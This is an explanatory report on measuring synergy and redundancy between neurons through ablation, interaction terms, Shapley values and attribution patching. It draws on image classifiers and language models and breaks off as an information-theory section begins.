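# Measuring synergy between neurons at intermediate layers of neural networks

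## What it means for neurons to be synergistic

Neurons in an artificial neural network are synergistic when their joint contribution to the network's behaviour exceeds the sum of their separate contributions. The opposite is redundancy, where the neurons' contributions overlap and a second neuron adds little once the first is there. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained network by working out what its internal parts compute, and much of this work scores the parts one at a time. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review of the field, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) give one reason single neurons are awkward units of explanation. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and one concept spreads over many neurons. A good part of what a network does may therefore depend on groups of neurons,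 and researchers need a way to separate a group's effect from the effects of its members.

### Layers, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network converts an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a list of numbers and passes it through a sequence of layers, each of which turns one list into the next. A neuron is one entry in a layer's list, and its value is called its activation. In the simplest networks, the activation is a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, put through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations vary with the input.

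Most current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) supplied much of the vocabulary for analyzing them. For each token, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and all the layer outputs so far.

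A transformer layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information from one token's stream to another's. The heads run in parallel, and their outputs add up. The second part, the MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), works on each token separately, and researchers usually call its internal entries the neurons of a transformer. *Hedonic Neurons* (Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues, 2025) describes the version in Meta's LLaMA-3 models. Two weight matrices, "up" and "gate", each expand the stream vector into a longer list. The block applies a smooth nonlinear function to the gate list, then multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Each product is one neuron's activation. A third matrix, "down", shrinks the list of activations back to the width of the stream, and each neuron contributes its activation times its own column of that matrix. According to Elhage and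 colleagues, an MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream vector by an unembedding matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) writes the final stream vector as the sum of the initial vector, every attention output and every MLP output. Experimenters often use the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one as their score. A readout is any function that turns the activations at some layer into the score. A unit is any component whose contribution an experimenter measures, whether a neuron, a head or a single coordinate of the stream.

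### Ablation

Neuroscientists and machine learning researchers both test whether a neuron matters by silencing it and seeing how the output changes, a method called ablation. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that this is technically difficult for single neurons in a brain but easy in an artificial network, where an experimenter can change any activation at will. The experimenter overwrites a unit's activation with a neutral value, reruns the rest of the network and compares the network's scores before and after the change.

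Researchers can choose what counts as neutral. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over a dataset, which keeps the typical level and removes whatever was specific to the input. Resample ablation replaces it with the unit's activation on another input. If the two inputs match closely, the removal can be quite targeted, and researchers then tend to call it activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with activations copied from "The Louvre is in". This changes the landmark but keeps the language and the kind of question the same.

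Chowdhury and colleagues use a fourth kind of ablation. They study models after fine-tuning, a second round of training on a narrower task, which in their case adds a small update to the MLP weights. To ablate a neuron, they restore its weights from before the update. The neuron still does what it did in the original model, so the experiment measures only what fine-tuning added.

When a neuron is ablated, the choice of replacement value can affect the result more than the neuron itself does. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which replacing a value does damage. It deletes information that later layers needed, and it may also "spoof" those layers by inserting information that belongs to a different input or fits no input at all. Only the damage from deletion reflects the unit's importance. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the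 constant replacement value that hurts the model least. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right completion is "John". For the median component, the damage under the best constant was 33.0% of the damage under mean ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 11.1% of that under zero ablation, so most of the damage these usual methods measured in this test came from spoofing.

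Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found a comparable spread when they ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B. The model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 49.7% when activations were replaced with means, to 48.0% with zeros, and to between 17.9% and 27.0% with activations resampled from random text. The larger drop from resampling may not apply when the resampled activations come from a matched input, because the random text was unrelated to the original input. No replacement value is neutral for every purpose, and *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that zeros and means take the network too far from any state it could actually reach.

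Whatever the replacement, the basic quantity is the drop. For a set S of units,

D(S) = score of the intact network − score with S ablated.

The drop is positive if the units raise the network's score and negative if they lower it. First-order ablation measures the drop D(i) for each unit i while leaving every other unit intact.

### The pairwise interaction and its sign

Four runs of the network are enough to tell whether two units interact: one with both present, one without i, one without j and one without either. The pairwise interaction is

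Δ(i,j) = score with both − score without i − score without j + score without both.

Call the intact score s. The other three scores are then s − D(i), s − D(j) and s − D(i,j). Substituting these into the definition, the s terms cancel, which leaves Δ(i,j) = D(i) + D(j) − D(i,j), or

D(i,j) = D(i) + D(j) − Δ(i,j).

Logic gates illustrate what the sign means. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. In the table, both inputs start at 1, ablating an input sets it to 0, and the score is the output. The last row uses addition instead of a gate.

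| Output | Both present | Without A | Without B | Without both | D(A) | D(B) | D(A,B) | Δ(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| A OR B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A + B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The inputs of the AND gate have value only together, so Δ is positive, which means they are functionally synergistic. Δ is negative for the OR gate because either input can replace the other, and this is called functional redundancy.

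Removing synergistic neurons together does less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone, while removing redundant neurons together does more. In the AND gate, the single drops sum to 2, but removing both inputs causes a drop of only 1, because removing the first already breaks the gate. In the OR gate, the single drops sum to 0 and the joint drop is 1. The phrase "more than the sum of the parts" applies to what synergistic units produce together, not to the damage from removing them. An experimenter who ablates a group and finds more damage than the single ablations predicted has therefore found redundancy, and would be wrong to report synergy.

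Published papers use different signs for the interaction. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, use the same sign as this report, and *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) states that positive values indicate synergy and negative ones redundancy. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, use a cross-interaction that equals −Δ for pairs, so their AND-like pairs are negative. Chowdhury and colleagues call positive values synergy, but the formula in the September 2025 version of their paper equals −Δ, so applying it to the table would label the OR gate synergistic. From here on, positive Δ means synergy and negative Δ means redundancy, regardless of the sign used in a source.

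Δ(i,j) is also the amount by which i's contribution shrinks when j is absent. With j already removed, i contributes D(i,j) − D(j), and subtracting this from D(i) gives Δ(i,j). An input to an AND gate contributes 1 when the other input is on and 0 when it is off, while for an OR gate these values are reversed. First-order ablation removes one input at a time and leaves everything else intact, so it finds both inputs of an AND gate and neither input of an OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda show that starting from a corrupted run and restoring one input at a time instead finds both inputs of the OR gate and misses those of the AND gate.

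In transformers, Heimersheim and Nanda expect AND structures where one component depends on another earlier in the network, and OR structures where components work in parallel, such as heads that back each other up. However, two components in series can have a positive Δ even if neither combines any inputs. If A's only effect is to pass its value to B, and B passes it on to the output, removing either one breaks the chain and removing both does no more harm, so Δ is +1. Two neurons in the same layer cannot form such a chain, so a nonzero Δ between them requires a nonlinear step later in the network. If only weighted sums lie between them and the score, Δ is exactly zero, as in the last row of the table.

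### Three or more units

For larger groups the definition extends by inclusion and exclusion: add the score of the intact network, subtract the scores with one unit missing, add those with two missing, and so on with alternating signs. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, give the general formula in this form, as removals from a full set. In terms of drops, three units give

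Δ(i,j,k) = D(i) + D(j) + D(k) − D(i,j) − D(i,k) − D(j,k) + D(i,j,k).

Solving for the joint drop yields

D(i,j,k) = D(i) + D(j) + D(k) − Δ(i,j) − Δ(i,k) − Δ(j,k) + Δ(i,j,k).

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove the corresponding statement for sets of any size and conclude that the scores of individual components do not necessarily predict the effect of ablating those components together.

The triple interaction measures how much the interaction of two units depends on the third, and its sign no longer distinguishes AND from OR. In a three-input AND gate, removing any one input lowers the output by 1, and the pairwise and triple interactions are all +1. In a three-input OR gate, removing one or two inputs has no effect because any remaining input keeps the output at 1, so the pairwise interactions are all 0. Removing all three lowers the output to 0, and the triple interaction is again +1. Pairwise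 testing would therefore make three perfectly redundant units look unrelated and individually unimportant.

Δ(i,j) depends on which other units are present. In a three-input OR, two of the inputs have Δ = −1 when the third is ablated and Δ = 0 when it is intact. Tsai and colleagues include this dependence in the definition, where a pair interacts "in the presence of" a given set of units. One remedy is to average Δ over many possible sets of other units, as the interaction indices related to Shapley values do.

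Averages of that kind take a lot of compute, as does any complete search. A layer of 1,000 neurons requires 1,000 single ablations, 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples, and it has 2^1,000 possible subsets, or roughly 10^301. Each test also has to run over many inputs. Real layers are often wider. A residual stream of 10,000 dimensions with the usual fourfold expansion gives 40,000 neurons and about 800 million pairs. Every study of groups therefore has to leave some groups out or use estimates instead of exact measurements.

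### Two meanings of "first-order"

So far "first-order" has meant removing one unit at a time, but the usual estimate of these effects is also first-order in the calculus sense, because it approximates a function by its slope. The gradient of the score with respect to an activation is the rate at which the score changes as the activation moves slightly, and a single backward pass through the network gives this rate for all units. Multiplying each unit's gradient by the change in activation that an ablation would cause gives an estimate of the ablation's effect without performing it. This method is called attribution patching. It needs one backward pass per prompt, while exact measurement needs one intervention for each component on each prompt (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*).

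*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives a function for which the gradient estimate completely misses the effect of zero ablation. Let the score be f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. If a unit has activation x = 2, zero ablation lowers the score from 1 to 0. But the slope at x = 2 is 0, so the gradient estimate of this drop is 0 × 2 = 0.

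Real networks have such flat stretches too. *AtP* (2024) traces many missed components to saturated attention, where a small nudge changes nothing but a full replacement changes a lot. The estimates in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) correlated only weakly with exact effects on the connections between components (R² = 0.27), though the paper otherwise favours the method. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) finds that the main source of error is the curvature of the network after the unit. Across three model families, that curvature was 2 to 66 times the component's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04).

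Even perfect estimates of single effects would not include interactions. Suppose the score is the product a × b, with both activations at 1. The gradient with respect to each is 1, so the estimated drop from ablating either unit is 1, which is exactly right. Ablating both also lowers the score by 1, but the single estimates add up to 2. They omit the mixed second derivative of the score times the two changes in activation, which for this product equals Δ = +1. Zhang and Wang note that ablating units jointly adds one such term for every pair, and that the computation needed to measure them all grows with the square of the number of units. Their correction omits these terms because it is meant for single effects. Zhang and colleagues, who correct gradient estimates using a few exact measurements, also warn that accurate single effects do not guarantee a faithful account of components under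 joint intervention.

### Functional and statistical synergy

Everything above concerns functional synergy, which an experimenter finds by intervening. Statistical synergy is information about a target that is available only to someone who observes several units together, and it can be measured from recorded activations without intervening. The two can disagree completely, so a high statistical score does not predict what ablation will find. The standard example is exclusive or, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is on. If each input is a fair coin toss, either one alone carries no information about the output, but the two together determine it, so all of the information is synergistic. Suppose both inputs are on and we ablate them to zero. The score, which here is the output, is 0 with both inputs intact, 1 without A, 1 without B, and 0 without both. This gives Δ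 = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, and the negative sign indicates functional redundancy. Averaged over all four input combinations, Δ is −0.5.

### What every measurement has to fix

Gevaert and Saeys show that three choices define many removal-based scores: which behaviour of the model to explain, how to remove a part, and how to summarise the results. When the parts are inside a network, an experimenter has to choose the units, the value that replaces them, the score, and the layer at which to measure the effect. Each choice can change the size of an interaction, and some can reverse its sign.

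For the product a × b, Δ depends on the replacement value. With both activations at 1, zero ablation gives Δ = +1. Mean ablation with both means at 0.5 gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = +0.25. If instead a has a mean of 0.5 and b a mean of 1.5, the result is 1 − 0.5 − 1.5 + 0.75 = −0.25. The sign changes, even though the network is the same, because a is above its mean on this input and b is below its mean.

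The choice of score can also make units appear to interact. Suppose two units each add 2 to the logit of a yes-or-no answer. Their effects on the logit are additive, so Δ is 0. If the score is the probability instead, Δ can be nonzero, but only because the curve that converts logits into probabilities is nonlinear. If the logit without the two units is 0, the probability is 0.50 with neither unit, 0.88 with either one alone and 0.98 with both. Δ is then 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28, and the units look redundant. If the logit without them is −4, the corresponding probabilities are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.50, so Δ is +0.28 and the same units look synergistic.

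The layer where the score is read determines how many steps of this kind lie between the neurons and the score. If the score is read at the network's output, every layer after the neurons can add to the interaction or cancel it. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this by scoring neurons with a layer-local logit, computed by applying a copy of the model's final output head directly after the layer that contains the neurons.

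## Scoring neurons one at a time

It is more common to measure the drop D(i) at the network's final output, and researchers learned much of how to interpret it by studying image classifiers. These networks have an obvious score, the share of images they label correctly, and contain many neurons that respond mainly to one kind of thing, such as dog heads or bicycle wheels. Researchers could use ablation to test the natural assumption that a classifier depends on these neurons.

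### Selective neurons in image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ran the check on three networks: a small network with two hidden layers that reads handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network that sorts small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes (ImageNet). In a convolutional network, each filter slides across the image and produces a grid of activations called a feature map. The experimenters treated each map as one unit and ablated units by fixing their activations at zero.

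For every unit they also computed a class selectivity index,

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's mean activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its mean activation on all the others. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that is active for only one class scores 1. If classifiers rely on selective units, ablating those units should do the most damage. In the digit network the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective feature maps tended to matter less. Early layers produced most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that explaining networks through such units may mislead.

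Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, also removed units one at a time, but scored each unit by its effect on individual classes. They trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, on ImageNet and on Places, a dataset with 365 scene classes. One unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy is an average over all 365 classes, so a 23-point loss in one class lowers it by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

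Each class has only 200 test images, so the largest of 365 drops in class accuracy will look big partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on random directions, each a mixture of many units, and found smaller maximum drops than for the units themselves. Selective units also tended to have larger maximum drops. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, accepted this result but put the correlation at only about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many others were unimportant.

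Both studies also removed units in groups. For each scene class, Zhou and colleagues kept removing the unit whose loss hurt accuracy on that class most. Class accuracy fell by about 28% on average after five units and by more than 40% after ten, while removing random units changed almost nothing. We can't tell from these curves alone whether the units are synergistic or redundant, because that requires comparing the drop from removing a group with the sum of the drops from removing each of its units alone.

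Redundancy is easier to see in networks trained with dropout, which switches off a random fraction of the units at every training step. Morcos and colleagues pointed out that a network can compensate by copying one unit's information to several others, making only as many copies as it needs to keep working. When they trained networks with dropout on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, accuracy held up until the fraction of units ablated reached the dropout fraction, then fell quickly. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, the maximum class drop shrank for every unit in the layer, although the network lost only 2% of its accuracy. A low D(i) may therefore mean that training spread the information across units, rather than that unit i lacks relevant information.

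### Removing neurons in ranked order

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, considered single ablation too weak a test because most trained networks have more neurons than they need, so removing one often has little effect whatever that neuron does. They cite experiments by Meyes and colleagues in which ablating two neurons together often did more damage than the two single ablations combined, which makes those pairs redundant in the terms used here.

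Amjad and colleagues instead ranked the neurons, ablated them cumulatively from either end of the ranking, and compared the results with ablation in random order. One of their rankings used mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's output reduces uncertainty about the class. Another used a version of class selectivity based on how much a neuron's outputs for one class differ from its outputs overall. For both, they recorded only whether the neuron was on or off. Their fully connected networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons for MNIST and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and four hidden layers of 250 to 500 neurons for CIFAR-10. They averaged results over 50 networks each for MNIST and FashionMNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10 to reduce the effect of random variation in training.

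Across the whole MNIST network, removing the least informative neurons first did more damage than removing neurons at random, and the gap was large in networks trained with dropout. This agrees with Morcos and colleagues and seems to imply that a network needs its informative neurons least. Within a single layer, however, removing informative neurons generally did the most damage in networks with ReLU activations.

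Differences between the layers explain the reversal. Neurons in the second layer individually carry more information about the class, but their information overlaps, so the network can lose many of them. Neurons in the first layer carry little information about the class on their own, yet the second layer computes everything from their outputs. A ranking that pools both layers puts the first layer at the bottom, so an experimenter who removes the lowest-ranked neurons first removes the ones the second layer depends on. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group reverses when the groups are pooled. Amjad and colleagues advise against comparing such measures across layers. They also report that the relationship was weak in networks with sigmoid activations or batch normalization, a technique that rescales activations during training.

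In the fourth hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 networks, 100 of the most informative neurons were enough for full accuracy, but the experimenters had to remove about 250 before the network could no longer classify. With this much overlap between neurons, ablating a single one should usually reduce accuracy very little.

Ablation also cannot show whether a network needed to develop selective neurons, because it tests only the solution that training reached. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos controlled selectivity during training by adding a term to the training objective. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks did not need to learn class selectivity, and learning it sometimes impaired them. However, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) presents evidence that selectivity matters during the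 first epochs (passes through the training data).

### What a perfect single ablation leaves out

D(i) can be misleading even when it is measured exactly, because it misses both inputs of an OR gate and counts the output of an AND gate twice.

Philosophers of causation call the OR case overdetermination, where an effect has several causes and each would have been enough. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that overdetermination is common in neural networks, since engineers can often remove many of a network's weights without hurting performance much. Ablation methods therefore probably find a smaller share of the relevant components than their users expect, and it is unclear how many or what kinds of components they miss. Some backup components also stay inactive until the main component is removed, so experimenters have to ablate it first to find them.

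Game theory gives an exact account of what D(i) measures. Let N be the set of all n units, and let v(S) be the score when only the units in a coalition S are intact. The marginal contribution of unit i to S is the amount it adds by joining, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The single drop is

D(i) = v(N) − v(N without i),

which is the marginal contribution that completes the full network. There are 2^(n−1) coalitions that unit i could join, and first-order ablation tests only this one. In an OR gate, the other input is always there to cover for the missing one. In an AND gate, the partner is always there to make each input look indispensable.

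### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game, takes all the coalitions into account. Imagine removing the units one after another until none is left, and charge each unit with the fall in score at the moment it goes. A unit's Shapley value φ(i) is its average charge over all n! possible orders. Grouping together the orders that leave the same coalition intact gives an equivalent formula,

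φ(i) = (1/n) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n−1, |S|),

where S runs over all coalitions without i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such coalitions with the same size as S.

Two inputs can be removed in only two orders. In the AND gate, removing A first lowers the output from 1 to 0, and removing B afterwards changes nothing. Removing B first swaps the two effects, so each input's average effect is one half. In the OR gate, removing A first leaves the output at 1, and removing B afterwards lowers it to 0. Removing B first again swaps the effects, so each input also averages one half. In both gates, the two averages sum to 1, the whole output.

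The interaction explains where the halves come from. If A goes first, its charge is D(A). If A goes second, its charge is D(A,B) − D(B), which equals D(A) − Δ(A,B). The average is

φ(A) = D(A) − Δ(A,B)/2.

The Shapley value thus corrects the single drop by splitting the interaction equally between the two units. In larger networks, the correction subtracts half of every pairwise interaction that involves the unit, adds a third of every triple interaction that involves it, and continues with alternating signs for larger groups. In a three-input OR gate, only the triple interaction is nonzero, so each input receives one third.

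Ghorbani and Zou (2020) justify the formula in *Neuron Shapley* as the only one that satisfies all of these properties. The values add up to the total performance. A unit that doesn't change the score in any coalition receives zero, and two units interchangeable in every coalition receive equal values. If the score is a sum of two scores, such as accuracy on two test sets, a unit's value is the sum of its values for each.

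### From lesions to filters

Neuroscientists ran into the same problem when studying lesions. Damaging one part of a brain often has little visible effect because other parts compensate, and experimenters who damage several parts at once need a way to divide the effect among them. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, used the Shapley value for this and named the method multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. They applied it to a computer model of the circuit that controls swimming in the lamprey, an eel-like fish, and to experiments that temporarily switched off parts of cats' brains by cooling them.

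Biologists can rarely test every combination of lesions. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) reanalysed laser ablations of eight pairs of sensory neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. Eight pairs have 256 combinations, of which the original experimenters had tested 31. Kaufman and colleagues trained a statistical model on those 31 results to predict the rest. In cross-validation, the model explained 65% to 80% of the variation, depending on the chemical the worms were seeking. The neuron pair ASE contributed most to finding every chemical. The pair ASH had a negative contribution, meaning that worms did better on average without it.

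For three of the four chemicals, ASE and ASH also had a negative interaction, meaning that ASE contributed less when ASH was intact. This counts as functional redundancy by the definition used here, even though ASH cannot substitute for ASE. Other experiments link ASH to avoiding toxic chemicals, and Kaufman and colleagues interpret the result as mutual suppression. A negative Δ can therefore mean either that two neurons substitute for each other or that they oppose each other, and the signs of their individual contributions help distinguish these cases.

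Researchers can in principle ablate any combination of units in an artificial network, but there are too many units to test every combination. Ghorbani and Zou therefore used sampling to estimate Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. They ablated a filter by replacing its output with its mean. Their algorithm removes the filters in a random order, records the change in accuracy after each removal, and averages each filter's changes over many orders. Two shortcuts reduce the computation. Once accuracy falls below a threshold, the algorithm records a change of zero for the remaining filters in that order. It also keeps a confidence interval for every filter and continues sampling only those that could still be either in or out of the top 100. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, this second shortcut reduced the samples needed from around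 100,000 to under 10,000 for most filters.

Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou also compared their ranking with others on four classes, including zebras and carousels. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values generally destroyed recognition of the class more effectively than removing those with the largest D(i). This is direct evidence that averaging over coalitions finds important filters that D(i) ranks too low.

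Negative values were also useful. In a SqueezeNet that classified faces by gender, removing the filters with the most negative values raised accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%.

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) brings the lesion method back to deep learning under its original name. It replaces the single value per unit with a map of the unit's contributions to every pixel, token or logit in the network's output.

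### What the average hides

A Shapley value is still one number per unit, and very different mechanisms can produce the same number. In the table, both inputs start at 1 and ablation sets them to 0.

| Score | D(A) | D(B) | D(A,B) | Δ(A,B) | Shapley value of each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | ½ |
| A OR B | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | ½ |
| (A + B) / 2 | ½ | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| 1 if A = B, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +2 | 0 |

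Shapley values alone do not distinguish the AND gate, the OR gate, and two inputs that do not interact, whereas single drops do. Averaging gives the inputs of the OR gate nonzero scores, but it also removes the information about how the inputs combine.

In the last row, two neurons help only when both are present or both are absent. Ghorbani and Zou use this example to show why interactions need to be considered, and they note that the Shapley formula takes all of these settings into account. However, each neuron adds 1 when the other is present and subtracts 1 when the other is absent, so these contributions cancel and each neuron receives a Shapley value of zero. Single ablation gives both neurons a drop of 1.

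Keeping the interactions avoids the problem but makes the description longer. Kaufman and colleagues did this for five yeast genes that help cells survive ultraviolet damage. They fitted a formula with a weight for every subset of genes and then discarded the small weights. Every remaining term contained the gene RAD18, so losing that gene alone would reduce predicted survival to zero. RAD18 was also among the two most important genes by Shapley value, but the Shapley values did not show that the other genes depend on it.

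### How the replacement value changes the score

Both D(i) and the Shapley value depend on what value replaces the missing activation. The image-classifier studies mostly used zero. Morcos and colleagues compared zero with the mean in their CIFAR-10 networks and found that the mean did significantly more damage. In transformers, zero tends to do more damage than the mean. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) calls zero ablation too aggressive because all components share the residual stream, so zeroing even an irrelevant one can disturb later components that matter. The results probably differ because a ReLU unit already outputs zero whenever it is off, while later transformer layers may rely on a component's typical output always being present.

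Pochinkov and colleagues proposed another option, peak ablation, which sets each ablated neuron to the value it takes most often. With half of its attention neurons ablated this way, Mistral 7B kept 51.3% accuracy, slightly more than with mean or zero ablation. But in a vision transformer, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable, and in the text model RoBERTa with 90% of the neurons ablated, zero ablation left 11.2% accuracy and peak ablation only 6.4%.

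Li and Janson's optimal ablation has a firmer justification. A replacement that ignores the input is either a constant or a random draw from a set of constants. The expected drop in performance from a random draw is the average of the drops from those constants, so it cannot be smaller than the drop from the best one. The best constant, which optimal ablation uses, therefore gives the smallest expected drop of any replacement that ignores the input.

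The choice of replacement also changes which components look important. As a reference, Li and Janson used a replacement tailored to their task, taking activations from the same sentence with different names. The drops from optimal ablation had a rank correlation of 0.907 with this reference, compared with 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for means and 0.590 for zeros. When measuring interactions, however, the best constant for a unit may change once another unit is ablated. If an experimenter tunes the constants separately for each run, the four terms of Δ no longer combine the same two interventions.

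A more general objection is that ablation puts a network into states it never enters on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this can happen even when every replacement is a natural value. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first neuron's value at the disc's rightmost point with the second neuron's value at its topmost point gives a point √2·r from the centre, which is outside the disc even though each value occurs naturally. The same holds for nearly every shape. The exception is a box aligned with the neurons' axes, where any combination of natural values is natural.

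Grant and colleagues also measured such departures in three widely used intervention methods, but did not conclude that the methods are invalid. A displacement is harmless for many purposes if it has no effect on the following layers. It is harmful if it activates a pathway that the network does not normally use, because the experimenter may then attribute the new pathway's effect to the old one. Whether a displacement is harmful depends partly on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

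The last row of the table shows how an unused pathway can look like synergy. Suppose two neurons always carry the same value on natural inputs, and a later neuron lowers the score whenever they differ. The score on natural inputs is then always 1, and the pair has no influence on it. Ablating one neuron creates a mismatch and lowers the score by 1, while ablating both removes the mismatch and leaves the score unchanged. This gives Δ = +2, a strong interaction that plays no part in the network's normal behaviour. The single ablations put the network in unnatural states, but the joint ablation may leave it in a natural one, so the usual intuition that removing more units takes a network further from its training data fails for correlated neurons.

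### When single scores are enough

Despite these problems, one-at-a-time scores have worked surprisingly well in a large language model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model receives the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and the model's score is the logit of the correct verb form ("are") minus the logit of the wrong one ("is"). The experimenters gave each MLP neuron an attribution score, then tested the group of neurons with the highest scores, called a circuit. They used 300 pairs of sentences to choose the neurons for each of four sentence patterns and 40 further pairs to test them.

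The method estimates each neuron's effect on the score using gradients rather than ablations. It multiplies the difference in the neuron's activation between the singular and plural versions of the sentence by the gradient of the score. Ordinary gradients are unreliable in a network with many nonlinear steps, so Arora and colleagues used RelP, a variant that treats each of these steps as a fixed linear one in the backward pass. RelP needs one backward pass, while the version of integrated gradients they compared it with needed ten.

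RelP also splits the credit for a product between its factors, much as the Shapley value does. Ordinary gradients count a product a × b twice, once for each factor. RelP halves the gradient wherever two signals multiply, so each factor receives one half when both activations are 1. The result is still a score for each individual neuron.

Arora and colleagues tested each circuit in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of the original score that remains when they replace every neuron outside the circuit with its mean. Completeness is the share that remains when they replace the neurons in the circuit instead, so it should be close to zero, despite its name. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and with about 200 both measures were nearly perfect. Circuits had to be about 100 times larger when their units were the outputs of the MLP blocks instead of the neurons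 inside them.

Even one neuron can have a consistent effect. The experimenters asked a related model 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 changed the top answer from the capital to the name of the state in most cases. For the Dallas question, they also rescaled six small clusters of neurons separately, and the top answer changed for every cluster except the one representing the concept of a state. That cluster may contribute little, or other neurons may compensate for it. Rescaling one cluster at a time cannot distinguish these explanations.

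For the agreement task, the completeness test partly answers the objection to scoring neurons one at a time. The model stopped choosing the right verb after losing the circuit. If neurons outside the circuit could have taken over, as in an OR gate, it would have kept choosing correctly. The ranking therefore had not missed a large backup among the other neurons, at least for these simple sentence patterns and when the removed neurons were replaced by their means.

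Neither test measures how the neurons inside the circuit combine. Suppose each of 100 neurons supplied one hundredth of the score, or all 100 were necessary, or any one of them was sufficient. In all three cases, the score would stay the same with the circuit intact and fall to zero with the circuit removed. Distinguishing these cases requires ablating parts of the circuit and comparing the drop in score from ablating several neurons at once to the drops from ablating each one alone.

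## Statistical synergy in the hidden layers of small classifiers

One way to find out whether neurons work together is to ablate groups of them. Another is to measure their statistical synergy, which leaves the network intact. Researchers record activations on many inputs, then use information theory to calculate how much information the neurons carry about the correct label, separately and jointly.

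### Entropy, mutual information and XOR

The entropy of a variable X measures how uncertain its value is, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

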